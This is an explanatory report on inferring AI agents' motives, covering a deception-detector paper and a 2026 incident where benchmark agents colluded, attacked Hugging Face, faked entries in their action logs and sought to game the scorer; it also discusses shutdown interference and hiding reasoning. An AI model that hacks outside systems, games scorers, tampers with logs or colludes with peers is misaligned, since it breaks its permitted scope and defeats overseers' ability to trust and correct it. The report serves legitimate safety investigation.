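The suspected puzzle shows why an action alone is such weak evidence of a language model's goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often lets an observer infer the third. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the goal and the beliefs are uncertain.

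Suppose that a model that wants to survive interferes with a shutdown 90% of the time if it thinks the shutdown is real, and 10% of the time if it thinks it is in a puzzle. For a model that wants to complete its task, the figures are the other way round. If both beliefs are equally likely, interference has a probability of 50% under either goal, so its weight of evidence is zero. If investigators learn that the model thought it was in a puzzle, the weight for "complete the task" over "survive" becomes:

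ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

If they learn that it thought the shutdown was real, the weight is −2.20. The same action supports opposite conclusions, depending on what the model believed. (This is a separate difficulty from the proofs that different rewards can fit the same behaviour.)

Beliefs are hard to establish because a prompt can change them or lead the model to act a part. In one test, a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a Secret Service agent who knew of a security breach, and the President then asked it whether there had been one. It lied, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think this prompt changed what the model believed about itself, in which case the false statement was not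 a lie. Telling the model that it could stop role-playing nearly always ended the act in scenarios like the first, so a follow-up question can help distinguish role-playing from a changed belief.

A model can also give a false answer for a more ordinary reason than deception. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the user says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon and demands a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then added an explanation that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to admit this. It was probably trying to refuse while still following the format, although Smith and colleagues allow that it may have tried to deceive and been unable to suppress the explanation.

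One recommended test is to change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned that whining opens the door, without intending to mislead its owner. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit. Agents that use tools are somewhat easier to test this way, because their actions can contradict what they write, whereas a chatbot's only actions are its words.

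### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

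They concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly after information about how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, rather than answer keys. The best argument for this is that the agents had little use for somebody else's solution. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible in this sense.

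The agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. That belief gave them good reason to find out exactly what the scorer checked.

The belief was false because OpenAI had not included this check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had. An investigator who assumed that the agents knew how they were scored would have struggled to explain the attack as an attempt to pass the test.

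The attack was also unlikely to succeed. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs, but recognised that this was unlikely. As with the lottery ticket, the goal probability can be high even when the attainment probability is low.

Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers, including their written reasoning, and tag every motive they found.

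| Motive for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags can hardly separate the top two motives, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have been tagged with both. The AI agents also picked a primary motive for each attacker, choosing the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or records in about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say these two were often hard to tell apart, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution, a clue about the scorer, or both.

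The 100 agents all joined during the busiest hour, so they may not represent the agents that started the attack. Interest in Hugging Face began with an agent that wanted to see a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. An agent that later took a leading role wrote that it might find earlier agents' records for its exact task. Neither agent's reason was specifically about the scorer.

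Wijk and colleagues claim only moderate confidence. They did not have time to check the tags in detail, and the model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, made mistakes elsewhere in the investigation that they did not notice for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Adopting the agents' point of view would probably make the attackers seem better-intentioned than they were, but it is less clear why it would favour the scorer over the answer keys.

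Agents looking for information about the scorer should have lost interest when they found none. Activity did fall, but a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, probably because of some outside process, so the fall was not a useful test of their motives.

### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI agrees that the agents were trying to cheat. Its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (July 2026) explains that the models inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to ExploitGym and looked for secret information they could use. Small's *OpenAI shocked the world when its AI agents hacked another company* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI described the agents as searching for answers and called this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

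"Secret information" could include details of the scorer, so the July account is compatible with Wijk and colleagues' conclusion. "Searching for answers" fits that conclusion less well, at least for the agents that had a correct flag and an impossible task. In both accounts the agents' final goal is a passing score, but the accounts differ over what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would discourage agents that want answers, while removing impossible tasks would help more with agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

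OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The agents' reasoning supports this description and makes unclear instructions a much weaker explanation than in the shutdown tests. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

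Moral objections rarely changed what the agents did, but a few agents set limits. One refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had suggested the plan obeyed.

Some agents also seemed willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. They ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but might help others cheat. Actions that hurt an agent's own chances are usually better evidence of its motive than its words, but these agents often had little to lose. Many believed the scorer would fail them anyway because their records already showed a flag obtained in the wrong way. One of them judged that its chances of passing were already close to zero. Another agent, which thought it still had a good chance of passing, abandoned a risky experiment shortly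 before submitting its answer.

### How far to trust the reasons they wrote

Most of this evidence comes from the reasoning that agents wrote down while they worked. Smith and colleagues consider this reasoning a sound basis for judging current models when a model states its intention outright, because these models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. The researchers do not expect this to last, since future models may do more of their thinking internally or learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text.

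The Hugging Face agents seem to have made little effort to disguise their reasoning. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small faked entries. But the agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer would not read it. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on this text, which gives models less reason to make it look good. In this case, the agents' reasoning may be more trustworthy than parts of the record of their actions.

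The agents' text is better evidence for motives they mentioned than against motives they did not. Wijk and colleagues found many agents planning to get past automatic security checks but only rare, weak signs of wanting to hide from people. A plan to deceive people over several days would probably have left traces in the text, but a brief choice to keep quiet about something might not have.

An agent can also sincerely give a reason that had little to do with its decision. The maze-playing model had usually settled on a move well before announcing it, although changing its reasoning text could change the move. Many of the Hugging Face agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and they often joined whatever work was under way without much deliberation. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If joining in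 was largely a trained habit, like the dog's whining, the hope of learning about the scorer may have been a readily available justification.

Checking this would require evidence from training, which was outside the investigation's scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full inquiry should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Outsiders would also struggle to reinterpret the agents' reasoning, because OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty excerpts verbatim.

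A more direct test would be to repeat the situation with one change, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did. Investigators could give the agents a full description of the scorer and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. If they did, wanting information about the scorer could not have been their only reason. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and the investigators could not query it.
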